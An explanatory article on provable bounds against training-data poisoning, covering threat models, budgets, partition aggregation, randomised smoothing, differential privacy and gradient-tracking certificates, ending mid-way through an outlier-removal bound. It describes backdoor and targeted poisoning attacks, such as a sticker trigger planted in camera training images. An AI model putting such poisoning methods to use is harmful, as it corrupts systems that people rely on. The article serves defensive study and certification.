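# Data-poisoning robustness bounds: the assumptions behind them and how to justify them in a data-integrity risk assessment

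## Data poisoning and what a robustness bound claims

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. In the earliest known attack, in 2006, researchers misled a program that generates signatures for computer worms by feeding it fake network traffic. The US standards institute NIST (2025) includes this case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, along with later ones against spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

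A robustness bound is a proven limit on the damage any attacker can do by corrupting a limited part of the training data. As long as its premises hold, it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Most defences come without such a bound. Cryptographers can often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions, but NIST points out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. It adds that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Defences chosen this way may fail against new attacks.

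### How training data becomes behaviour

Most poisoning bounds concern classifiers, models that assign each input to one of several classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. A classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training sets their values. The developer collects examples, each an input paired with a label. The training program takes a small batch of them, measures how far the model's outputs lie from the labels (the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step many times. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the step in a form equivalent to this:

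new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient of the loss over the batch

The gradient measures how the loss changes with each parameter, averaged over the examples in the batch. A spam filter learns to associate a phrase with spam because many examples shift its parameters in the same direction, not because someone wrote a rule. An attacker who controls some of the examples therefore controls their contribution to the gradient.

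The attacker can insert new examples, delete existing ones, edit their inputs or change their labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter only the label, only the input, or both, which includes wholly fabricated examples. An attack that leaves the labels alone is called "clean-label", and it fits some real pipelines well. For example, makers of malware detectors draw their data from platforms where anyone can submit a file, but antivirus software supplies the label.

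Attackers can poison data without breaking into a system. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes data collection as the most exposed stage of the pipeline because developers rely on public datasets and material from the open web.

Attackers pursue three goals:

- General degradation, also known as an untargeted or availability attack. NIST describes spam emails stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on them starts to block legitimate messages, until it is useless.
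- A chosen error on a chosen input, or targeted attack. Someone who wants one malicious program to pass a malware detector plants several similar files labelled "harmless" in the training data. The detector works as before on everything else.
- A backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the input. Hershkovitz gives the example of a security camera that classifies anything bearing a small sticker as a safe object. To plant such a backdoor, the attacker adds the sticker to some training images and labels them "safe".

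Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually lowers its test accuracy, but targeted attacks and backdoors can leave test accuracy unchanged. A good score on a clean test set is therefore poor evidence that the training data were clean.

NIST also describes model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model's parameters directly. A bound on data poisoning does not cover this attack, so anyone who relies on the bound is assuming that it has not happened.

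### Integrity, quality and poisoning

Data integrity means freedom from accidental corruption as well as from poisoning. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as the absence of unauthorised or accidental change, destruction or loss. NIST's online glossary lists the same definition under *data integrity*, alongside narrower ones that mention only unauthorised change. The wider definition makes more sense for a trained model, because a conversion script that accidentally shifts a column of labels down by one row can do as much harm as an attacker.

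In practice, integrity controls are expected to detect any unauthorised or accidental change. Shirey defines an integrity service as one that makes changes detectable, and notes that the mechanism determines which changes it can detect. A single parity bit, for example, reveals a change only if an odd number of bits were altered.

Data quality, meaning whether the data are accurate, complete and suited to the task, is separate from data integrity. If annotators accidentally mislabelled one image in twenty and nobody has changed the files since, the dataset has perfect integrity but mediocre quality. Shirey makes the same distinction, using "data integrity" only for the constancy of the stored values and a different term for their correctness.

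Shirey also excludes the trustworthiness of the source from data integrity. If an attacker posts a poisoned image on a public website and the developer downloads it, the developer's records are unchanged and every checksum matches. Shirey would call this a failure of "source integrity", with data integrity intact. A data-integrity risk assessment for a trained model has to cover both, because checksums alone would miss one of the easiest routes of attack.

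A robustness bound holds whether changes to the data are deliberate or accidental. If it covers every possible change to ten examples, it also covers ten examples corrupted by accident. But an accident can affect more examples than that, since one faulty script can damage every record it processes.

### The form every bound shares

Poisoning bounds differ in their mathematics and agree in their logical shape:

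If premises P1 to Pn hold, then no attack that the threat model allows does more than D damage.

The threat model formally states what the attacker knows, may change and wants. Sosnin and colleagues define a set of permitted corruptions of the dataset, a training procedure that turns any dataset into parameters, and a measure of damage, such as the number of wrong answers on a test set. The worst attack is the permitted corruption that does the most damage after training, and D is a proven upper bound on that damage. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses a stricter measure for a single input, requiring the prediction to be the same under every permitted corruption. A certificate is a bound computed for one prediction or one trained model.

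Sosnin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, the training data, the settings and the starting parameters. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which presents a method for certifying a given model and training algorithm, makes the same assumption. This assumption needs no evidence, because a bound that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less.

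By contrast, each assumption that limits what the attacker may change removes attacks from consideration, and someone has to show that those attacks cannot happen. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) let the attacker alter only labels. Rose and Oprea let the attacker alter training inputs, training labels and the test input, but not add or remove training examples. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) allow insertions and deletions, which together can produce any edit. If someone uploads fifty new images to a site that a developer scrapes, Levine and Feizi's threat model covers the attack as long as the budget is large enough. Rose and Oprea's does not cover it at any budget, unless the developer caps the size of the dataset so that each new image displaces an old one.

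An upper bound can also be correct but much too high. A certification method is sound if it certifies only true claims, and complete if it certifies all of them. Sosnin and colleagues achieve both by encoding the whole training run as one optimisation problem, but so far this works only for small, linear models. Methods that scale further, such as *Abstract Gradient Training*, are sound but incomplete because they overestimate what the attacker can achieve. A missing certificate therefore does not mean that an attack exists.

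### Budget, radius and certified accuracy

The poisoning budget is the most corruption the threat model allows, as a count or as a share of the training data. Its unit differs between papers, so it needs checking every time. Levine and Feizi measure corruption by the symmetric difference, the number of examples found in one of two datasets but not in both. If the clean set is {a, b, c} and the poisoned set is {a, b, d}, the symmetric difference is {c, d}, so editing one example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. Rose and Oprea count the same edit once, so a budget of ten in their units corresponds to twenty in Levine and Feizi's.

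The certified radius is the largest poisoning budget for which a prediction is proved not to change. A toy version of Levine and Feizi's defence shows how it comes about. A developer splits a collection of emails into five groups, using a fixed rule that looks only at the content of each email, and trains one spam filter on each group. The five filters then vote on every new message. An inserted or deleted training email belongs to one group, so it can change one filter at most. A changed filter can take one vote from the winning class and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Hence, rounding down:

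certified radius = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

The full theorem also includes a correction for ties, which makes no difference with two classes and five filters. Suppose the developer now tests the vote on ten messages.

| Vote | Messages | Correctly classified | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certified radius at least that large. In the example, ordinary accuracy is 80%, and certified accuracy is 70% at radius 1 and 30% at radius 2.

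One of the five messages with a 4-to-1 vote is misclassified but still has a certified radius of 1, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is right. A radius of 1 also doesn't cover editing a single training email. The edited email may move from one group to another, changing two filters, and if both votes flip, 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 3.

Levine and Feizi's real ensembles are much larger. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they trained 1,200 models and certified the correct class for half of the test images against up to 448 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs, an ensemble of 50 models certified half of the test images against up to nine insertions or deletions. Nine is 0.018% of the training data and enough to cover four edited photographs. The ensemble's accuracy on clean test images was about 70%.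 Raising the number of models to 250 lowered clean accuracy to about 56%, and the number of changes certified for half of the images fell to five, because each model then had too little data to learn from.

These figures assume that the attacker can use the whole budget separately against each test input. A real attacker generally has to poison the data once for all targets, so accuracy under any single attack within the budget is at least the certified figure and may be much higher.

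The developer rarely has the clean dataset, only the collected one, which may already contain poison. The definition of the radius still applies, because the symmetric difference between two datasets is the same in both directions. A radius of nine computed on the collected data means that the prediction matches the one the clean data would have produced, provided that the two datasets differ by at most nine insertions and deletions. The computation cannot determine whether that condition holds.

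Rose and Oprea object to summarising robustness in one number, because a prediction might withstand slight changes to many images but fail under drastic changes to a few. They instead compute a region of tolerable combinations of the number of altered examples, the size of the changes to inputs and labels, and the change to the test input.

### One prediction or the average

Some theorems bound a classifier's average error instead of certifying single predictions. Levine and Feizi contrast their own result with a 2017 theorem by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, which limits a classifier's overall error assuming that test data and clean training data come from similar distributions. Such a theorem gives one figure for the whole system, including future inputs.

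A bound on the average error rate doesn't show which messages will be misclassified. If poisoning can add at most 2 percentage points to the error rate of a filter that handles a million messages, up to 20,000 more messages may be misclassified, possibly including the one the attacker cares about. A certificate for that message would rule this out, and Levine and Feizi's certificate needs no assumption about how the data are distributed, but each message needs its own. Someone worried about general degradation will want the bound on the average, while someone worried about an error the attacker chooses will want the certificate for that prediction.

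### Valid proofs with false premises

A robustness bound can mislead if its proof contains a mistake that invalidates the theorem, which a careful reader can find by checking the proof. It can also mislead if the proof is valid but one of its assumptions is false for the system being assessed. In that case the theorem is still true but does not apply to the system, and rereading the proof will not reveal the problem.

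Sosnin and colleagues state that their certificates hold for one fixed set of starting parameters and one fixed order of the training data. If a developer certifies one training run and then deploys a model from another run with a new random seed, the certificate is valid only for the first model.

Levine and Feizi found a subtler case in their own experiments. Their argument requires each model in the ensemble to depend only on its own group of examples. But the published training procedure they built on rescaled images with constants computed from the entire training set, even when it trained on a small subset. They noticed this and recomputed the constants for each group. Otherwise, one poisoned image could have influenced every model through the shared constants. The claim that one example can change at most one vote would then have been false, with no visible error in the mathematics.

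Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the word "guaranteed" leads users to expect more than certified robustness techniques can deliver, which is itself a security risk. They discuss certified robustness in general, mainly against inputs manipulated at the time of use, but the concern also applies to poisoning, where a certified radius is easy to quote without its conditions.

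Four groups of premises need evidence from outside the proof:

- How much of the data is corrupted. The guarantee lapses once the attacker exceeds the budget, and the budget is an input to the theorem.
- Which components are trusted. A trusted component is a part of the pipeline that the proof assumes the attacker cannot change, such as the training code, the rule that sorts examples into groups or, in a label-only threat model, every input in the training set.
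- What clean data look like. Theorems about average error need assumptions about the distribution of uncorrupted data, which the developer may never have seen in isolation.
- Whether the guaranteed property is the one that matters. An unchanged prediction may be an unchanged mistake, and a low average error may hide the single failure that the attacker wanted.

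## How guarantees for a single prediction are proved

A proof that certifies a prediction must use one argument to cover every poisoned dataset an attacker could produce, because there are too many to try individually. An attacker who may flip ten labels in a training set of 60,000 can choose them in more than 10^41 ways. Researchers have found four ways to build such a proof. They divide the data among separate models, train on random samples with added noise, use a guarantee from data privacy, or track how far the model's parameters can move during training. Each approach relies on different facts about training, so each needs different premises.

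### What the attacker may change

A threat model has to specify which operations the attacker can perform, on how many examples, and how far each example can move. The certification literature uses five main types of change:

- Insertion and deletion, which Levine and Feizi count by the symmetric difference.
- Replacement, where the attacker swaps some examples for others and the size of the dataset stays the same.
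- Removal alone. *Abstract Gradient Training* treats this case separately because privacy law can oblige a developer to delete people's data on request.
- Label changes alone, with every input left intact.
- Bounded change, where each altered example x′ must stay close to the original x.

Bounding a change requires a way to measure its size, usually a norm, which combines changes to many numbers into a single number. Suppose an attacker changes four pixels of an image by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

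| Norm | What it measures | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of features changed | 4 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 2 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one feature | 0.5 |

The threat model then sets a limit c and requires ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ c in the chosen norm. A small sticker on a photograph changes a few pixels by a lot, so the change is small in ℓ0 and large in ℓ∞. A faint tint over the whole photograph changes every pixel slightly, which makes it large in ℓ0 and small in ℓ∞.

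Converting a limit from one norm to another can make it much weaker. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 on a 28 by 28 pixel digit image allows an ℓ2 change of up to 2.8, because each of the 784 pixels can change by 0.1. An ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit gives no useful ℓ0 limit, because even a tiny change can alter every pixel.

A norm limit is justified only if there is a reason the attacker could not exceed it. Someone who can upload their own file to the training set can usually upload any file, so no norm limit applies to them.

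### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi's defence limits the damage by letting each example reach only one model. The developer chooses a number of partitions, k, and then:

1. computes a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on the example's content, and uses the remainder after division by k to choose its partition;
2. sorts the examples within each partition, fixes the random seed and trains one model per partition;
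3. takes a vote of the k models on each test input, with ties going to the class that has the lower index.

For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values to get the hash. Their Theorem 1 gives the radius. Let n(c) be the number of votes for the winning class c, and n(c′) the number for a rival c′. Let t(c′) be 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Then, rounding down:

certified radius = (n(c) − the largest value of [n(c′) + t(c′)] over all rivals) / 2

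The proof extends the argument for the five spam filters. After r insertions and deletions, at most r partitions have changed, and the models trained on the others vote as before. In the worst case, r models switch from c to the same rival c′, which leaves c with n(c) − r votes and c′ with n(c′) + r. Class c still wins if n(c) − r ≥ n(c′) + r + t(c′), and solving for r gives the formula.

The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that each insertion changes only one partition. If a developer instead assigned emails to partitions in rotation, by order of arrival, one extra email at the start would move every later email to the next partition, and every model would change. A rule that used the total number of emails could fail in the same way.

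An unchanged partition gives an unchanged model only if training is deterministic. Neural-network training normally uses a random starting point and data order, so Levine and Feizi sort the data and use the partition's number as the random seed. The partitions must also share no information, a condition that the normalisation constants described earlier would have broken.

The proof holds whatever the inserted examples contain, so it needs no norm limit. It also does not require the hash to be secret, because an attacker who knows the hash can choose which partitions to poison but can still affect at most r of them with r changes.

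#### A vote with 200 partitions

Suppose a bank classifies customer messages as fraud reports, card problems or general questions. It trains one model on each of 200 partitions. For one message, 150 models vote for "fraud report", 49 for "card problem" and 1 for "general question".

The radius is 50 whichever class wins ties, because 101/2 and 100/2 both round down to 50. After 50 changes, the worst possible vote between the top two classes is 100 to 99, and after 51 it is 99 to 100. The certificate therefore covers any mix of up to 50 insertions and deletions, or up to 25 edits, since each edit counts as two changes.

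A radius of 50 means 50 changes, whether the bank trained on ten thousand messages or ten million. Whether an attacker could plant 50 messages depends on how the bank collects its data.

A successful attack may need far more than 51 changes. The proof assumes that a single planted message can make a model vote however the attacker likes, but in practice one message among hundreds in a partition will often leave the model's vote unchanged.

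#### What the votes cost

With 3,000 partitions on MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against 509 insertions or deletions. Each model was trained on about 20 images and classified only about 50% of test images correctly, yet the vote was right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, they certified half of the test images against at most nine insertions or deletions. The CIFAR-10 photographs are much harder to learn from a few examples. With 1,000 partitions of about 50 images, single models were right 23% of the time and the vote 45%. Since the vote classified fewer than half of the test images correctly, no radius could hold for half of them.

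The method has this trade-off because the radius can never exceed k/2. A large radius therefore needs many partitions, which leaves less data for each model. Results for German traffic signs, a dataset with 43 classes and about 39,000 images, fell between those for the other two datasets. Fifty partitions gave 89% accuracy and a radius of 20 for half of the images, while 100 partitions gave 56% accuracy and a radius of four.

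Training takes a moderate amount of computation because each model is small. The 3,000 MNIST models took about 0.27 minutes each, or about 13.5 hours in total on a single graphics processor, and a developer can train them in parallel. At prediction time, however, every input must pass through all k models.

Levine and Feizi also offer a version for attackers who can change only labels. If every input is clean, each model can learn general visual features from all the training images without their labels, then use the labels in its own partition only. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, this raised the vote's accuracy to 89% and certified half of the test images against 392 label changes.

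This improvement depends on a strong assumption. In this version, a single altered image could influence the shared features and, through them, every model. This version also assigns examples by their position in a sorted list of inputs, and an insertion would shift those positions. It therefore gives no protection against an attacker who can add even one new image.

Later work has kept the basic design. Rose and Oprea list three more defences that partition the data deterministically, by Wang and colleagues (2022), Rezaei and colleagues (2023), and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024).

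### Random samples and added noise

Rose and Oprea's framework uses randomised smoothing. The developer trains many models on randomly altered versions of the data and outputs the class that they predict most often. To obtain one vote, the developer:

1. draws a small random sample from the training set, with replacement;
2. adds random noise to the features of each drawn example and, if needed, changes some labels at random;
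3. adds noise to the test input as well;
4. trains a model on the noisy sample and records its prediction.

Separate limits apply to how many training examples the attacker can alter and to how much their features, their labels and the test input can change. Setting the label limit to zero gives a clean-label attack. Allowing the test input to change covers a backdoor attack, because the attacker has to add the trigger to that input.

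#### Why a few poisoned examples rarely matter

The sampling alone gives a guarantee. Suppose an attacker has replaced 60 of 60,000 training examples, and each model trains on a sample of 100. A sample has a 0.999^100, or 90.5%, chance of containing no poisoned examples. The clean dataset would have produced those same samples, so the attack can affect at most 9.5% of training runs. It can lower the winner's share of the vote by at most 9.5 percentage points and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. The attack therefore cannot change the prediction if the winner leads by more than 19 points.

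Noise improves this figure when the attacker can make only bounded changes. Suppose the attacker can move each example by at most c = 1 in the ℓ2 norm, and the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 to every feature. The original and altered examples can then produce the same noisy version, so a sample containing a poisoned example may look just as it would have without the attack.

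Total variation distance measures this overlap. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a sample containing s altered examples, it is at most 2Φ(c√s / 2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rose and Oprea average this over the possible values of s:

total distance ≤ sum over s of [probability of drawing s altered examples × (2Φ(c√s / 2σ) − 1)]

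One altered example contributes a distance of 0.68 instead of 1. In the worked example, the total falls from 9.5% to about 6.6%, and the lead the winner needs falls from 19 points to about 13. But the noise also makes the models less accurate, which may reduce the winner's actual lead by more than it reduces the lead needed.

Total variation is the easiest measure to follow, but not the most precise. If a trigger can also move the test input by 1, the total variation distance is at least 0.68 even for a sample with no poisoned examples. The simple rule then requires a lead of more than 136 points, which is impossible. Rose and Oprea therefore combine more precise measures of the difference between distributions, which can still certify predictions on which nearly all models agree.

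#### Premises and results

The proof pairs each possible sample from the clean data with the sample from the poisoned data that uses the same positions. The two samples are equally likely because the datasets are the same size. Insertions and deletions break this pairing, so the framework covers only replacement.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot predict or influence the random draws. An attacker who knew which 100 examples each model would receive could spread poisoned examples across far more than 9.5% of the models.

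The vote shares are estimates too, because the developer can train only a finite number of models. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and set the error level of their statistical estimates at 0.1%. Partition aggregation has no sampling error, because it counts every vote of a fixed ensemble.

Limiting the size of each change helped only when the limit was tight. On MNIST, a feature limit of 1 gave a much larger certified radius than sampling alone, but the advantage almost disappeared at a limit of 2. Label noise helped only on tasks with two classes, because the label is the model's only signal of what to learn from an example.

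Combining sampling with noise worked best against backdoors. An earlier defence, RAB, adds noise to the full training set without sampling. Levine and Feizi point out that, on about 13,000 images of two digits, RAB's largest certificate covered a total ℓ2 change of only two pixels across the whole dataset. On the same kind of two-digit task, Rose and Oprea kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned, while RAB's certificates became trivial beyond 0.5%. Sampling accounts for the difference because most poisoned examples never enter a given sample, so the developer needs much less noise to hide the rest.

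### Guarantees from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a limit on how much one person's record can influence the result of a computation. Researchers developed it to stop a published result from revealing whether a particular person was in the data. When a model is trained with differential privacy, the limit also applies to a poisoned record, so the same mathematics yields a poisoning bound.

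Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use the standard definition. A randomised learner M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one item and any set S of possible models:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A small ε means that swapping one item hardly changes the probability of any outcome. δ allows for a small additional gap, so the guarantee is strongest when δ = 0. Developers achieve the property by adding random noise. Ma and colleagues study learners that add the noise to the training objective and learners that add it to the finished model. DP-SGD, a common method for neural networks, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise at every training step.

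#### From one poisoned example to many

The definition covers a difference of one item. To cover r items, Ma and colleagues change the clean dataset into the poisoned one in r steps, altering one item at a time. With δ = 0, each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. After r steps the factor is at most:

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(rε)

By this result, known as group privacy, r poisoned items can make a bad outcome at most e^(rε) times as likely, and a good outcome keeps at least e^(−rε) of its original probability. To change an expected outcome by a factor of τ, an attacker needs at least ln(τ)/ε poisoned items. At ε = 0.1, doubling the probability of an error takes at least seven poisoned items.

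Suppose a model trained on clean data would misclassify a certain message in 1% of training runs. The bound on that error probability grows quickly with the number of poisoned examples:

| Poisoned examples | Bound at ε = 0.1 | Bound at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.7% | No limit |
| 30 | 20% | No limit |
| 39 | 49% | No limit |
| 50 | No limit | No limit |

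"No limit" means the formula gives more than 100%. A privacy level that protects individuals well can therefore offer almost no protection against an attacker who poisons a few dozen examples.

A positive δ weakens the bound further, because each step adds another δ and the later steps multiply it:

error after r changes ≤ e^(rε) × original error + δ × (e^(rε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.1, increasing δ from 0 to 0.001 raises the bound at 30 poisoned examples from 20% to 38%. Ma and colleagues also note that when δ = 0, no number of changes can reduce the probability of a good outcome to zero, but when δ is positive, the bound no longer rules that out.

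#### What the privacy argument assumes

Ma and colleagues assume the attacker knows the full training set, the learning algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the noise actually drawn. They do not limit how much the attacker can change each example. Some privacy guarantees count a replacement as one change and others count it as a deletion plus an insertion, so the meaning of "differ by one item" needs checking in each system.

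The bound describes the probability of an outcome over many possible training runs. A bank that trains and deploys one model has the result of a single random run, and the bound cannot show whether that result was a favourable one. Certifying a fixed answer requires a vote over many randomised runs, as in smoothing.

Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on private learners to see how close an attacker could get to the theoretical bound on damage. The attacks succeeded when they poisoned enough examples, but they did less damage than the bound allows. The experiments could not determine whether the bound is too pessimistic or better attacks exist.

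#### Tighter accounting

A single pair (ε, δ) is a crude summary of a learner's behaviour. Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, use the full privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. They compute the profile for the whole attack, with all of its permitted changes. If p1 is a lower bound on the winner's original probability and p2 an upper bound on the runner-up's, the prediction is certified when:

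max over ε of e^(−ε)(p1 − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p2 − δ(ε)) > 1

The left-hand term is the lowest probability the winner can have after the attack, and the other term is the lowest probability that the result is something other than the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner must still be more probable than the runner-up.

Suppose the profile includes the pair ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. With p1 = 0.90 and p2 = 0.05, the terms are about 0.54 and 0.57, which add up to more than 1, so the prediction is certified. With p1 = 0.80 and p2 = 0.15, they add up to only 0.99, so this pair does not certify the prediction. Another pair in the same profile may still do so, which is why it helps to have the whole profile.

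Saxena and colleagues gain precision by treating each mix of insertions and deletions separately instead of assuming the worst of both. Their method also combines randomness in training with noise on the test input, so one certificate can cover both the poisoned training data and the test-time trigger of a backdoor attack. They apply it to DP-SGD and to partition aggregation, and report better certificates for DP-SGD than earlier work with a coarser analysis.

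### Tracking the parameters through training

Partition aggregation, smoothing and differential privacy all require the developer to train a model in a particular way. *Abstract Gradient Training* instead analyses a largely ordinary training run. It computes lower and upper limits for every parameter, and no permitted attack can push the parameter outside them.

At the start, both limits equal the parameter's initial value. For each batch of data, the program then:

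1. computes the range of outputs that the model could give, for every parameter value within the current limits;
2. computes the range of each example's gradient;
3. combines these ranges into limits on the average gradient, allowing for up to n poisoned examples;
4. updates the limits on each parameter.

After the last batch, the limits form a box that contains every model the attacker could have produced. If every model in the box makes the same prediction for a test input, that prediction is certified.

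#### One update by hand

Suppose a batch has four examples, whose gradients for one parameter are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Their average is 0.15. The attacker may replace one example with anything.

An inserted example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the average would have no finite bound. The method therefore requires clipping, which limits every gradient value to a fixed range, here −0.5 to 0.5. To push the average up, the attacker would replace the −0.1 with an example whose gradient is 0.5, raising the sum to 1.2 and the average to 0.30. To push it down, the attacker would replace the 0.4 with −0.5, lowering the average to −0.075.

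With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter now lies between 0.03 below and 0.0075 above its old value. Without an attack, it would have moved down by 0.015. The gradients in the next batch depend on this parameter, which is no longer known exactly, so the limits widen again even if that batch is clean.

#### Fixed order, fixed start

*Abstract Gradient Training* assumes that the data order is fixed, that the initial parameters are fixed, and that the attacker cannot influence settings such as the learning rate. The update step relies on all three assumptions. The calculation starts from one known set of parameters and follows one known sequence of batches. If a poisoned dataset led to a different sequence, its model might lie outside the box. These assumptions can be relaxed, but doing so loosens the bounds and requires more computation.

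The limits are often wider than necessary. The calculation takes the worst case separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to choose one set of examples to poison for all of them. It also allows n poisoned examples in every batch, while the guarantee for the whole dataset covers only n in total. Because the excess builds up during training, useful certificates often require large batches or short training. If the attacker cannot control the data order, the developer can use the likely spread of poison across batches to get a tighter but probabilistic guarantee.

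The method typically takes less than twice as long as normal training. It could also complement partition aggregation, whose vote-counting proof has to assume that a single planted message can flip the vote of the model trained on it. Bounds on that model's training run might show that the message cannot flip the vote.

### Solving the whole training run exactly

Sosnin and colleagues avoid this accumulated looseness with their exact method. They encode the training run as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

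Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker alters that example and 0 otherwise, and the variables sum to at most n. Other equations describe the model's outputs, the gradients and the parameter updates. The solver then searches for the permitted attack that does the most damage.

As it runs, the solver tracks the damage done by the most damaging attack it has found so far and an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, the certificate is exact and the attack found is the worst possible. If time runs out before then, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

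The premises are similar to those of *Abstract Gradient Training*. Each poisoned example must also take the position of the one it replaces. Arbitrary replacements must come from a bounded range of inputs, which is reasonable for pixels but must be justified for measurements with no natural maximum.

Every experiment used a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver proved exact results within its one-hour limit only for fewer than six label flips. Even so, existing incomplete methods gave certified accuracies of 0% in these settings, so they failed to certify some predictions that were in fact robust.

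#### Why exact answers are expensive

Better software may extend these limits, but a result by Gupta and colleagues suggests that no algorithm will remove them entirely. They consider an attacker who changes only labels and a developer who uses a linear classifier, and ask for the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the attacker's chosen answer on a target input. Deciding whether that number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

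The proof translates vertex cover, a known hard problem, into label poisoning. The task in vertex cover is to choose as few points of a network as possible so that every link touches a chosen point. Gupta and colleagues build one training example for each point and one for each link, arranged so that changing the labels of the examples for certain points flips the target's prediction exactly when those points touch every link. A fast method for finding the smallest label attack would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

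This result is for the worst case, and many real datasets are easier. Gupta and colleagues obtain a lower bound by splitting the data into parts, solving each part and adding up the answers. The sum is valid because a classifier that fits the whole poisoned dataset must also fit each part. On a dataset of handwritten digits with thousands of examples, their tool found a "0" that could be classified as a "4" after two label changes.

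This definition considers every linear classifier that fits the labels, so it does not depend on a random seed or a data order. But it assumes that training produces a classifier with no errors on the training set. A real training program may leave a few errors, and the prediction for the target could then change after fewer label flips than the bound suggests.

### Premises and costs compared

*Abstract Gradient Training* and the exact method suit a developer who wants to certify an existing training procedure, provided that clipping is acceptable when the attacker can replace examples freely. The other methods produce a new classifier, so the developer has to compare its accuracy with that of the model it would replace.

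| Method | Changes covered | Premises in the proof | Cost in accuracy | Cost in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation | Any insertions and deletions up to the radius | Hash uses only the example; deterministic training; no information shared between partitions | High on hard tasks: about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, 45% with 1,000 | One small training run per partition; every model runs on every input |
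| Partition aggregation for labels | Label changes only | All inputs are clean; no insertions or deletions | Lower: 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions | As above, plus one run to learn shared features |
| Random samples and noise | Replacement, with limits on features, labels and the test input | Dataset size unchanged; attacker cannot predict the draws; any norm limits hold | Small samples and noise both reduce accuracy | 1,000 to 10,000 training runs in Rose and Oprea's experiments |
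| Differential privacy | Any change to r examples, with a bound that weakens exponentially in r | Attacker cannot predict the noise; privacy parameters are correct for the training code | Noise and clipping can reduce accuracy | One run for a bound on probabilities; many for a certified vote |
| *Abstract Gradient Training* | Removal, replacement or bounded change | Fixed initial parameters, data order and settings; clipping for arbitrary replacement | Clipping, large batches or short training may reduce accuracy | Typically less than twice a normal run |
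| Exact mixed-integer method | Replacement or bounded change | Fixed initial parameters and data order; bounded input range | Restricted in practice to small linear models | Up to an hour per problem, with exact label-flip results only below six flips on 100 points |

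## Bounds on average error and what they assume about clean data

Unlike certificates for single predictions, bounds on average error require assumptions about what clean data look like. One reason is that the defences behind these bounds tend to remove unusual training examples or give them less weight, which requires some idea of what typical examples look like.

### Removing outliers before training

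Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a defender who discards training examples that look like outliers, then trains a classifier on the rest by minimising its loss. The attacker knows the defence and all n clean examples, and may add εn examples of any kind. Because ε is measured against the clean data, ε = 30% means poison makes up about 23% of the combined training set. The attacker cannot alter existing examples. This assumption suits a system that keeps collecting product reviews, where an attacker would have to break in to change a stored review.

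The filter uses the centroid of each class, the average of its examples. A "sphere" rule removes examples too far from their own class's centroid. A "slab" rule does the same but measures distance only along the line joining the two centroids.

The bound takes three steps:

1. Replace the loss on future test inputs with the average loss on the clean training data.
2. Add the loss on the poisoned examples that pass the filter. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total.
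3. Suppose that the defender trains on all the clean data, including the clean outliers that the filter really removes.

Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so its total cannot exceed that of any other model θ. Hence, for every θ:

worst-case loss ≤ average clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example that passes the filter)

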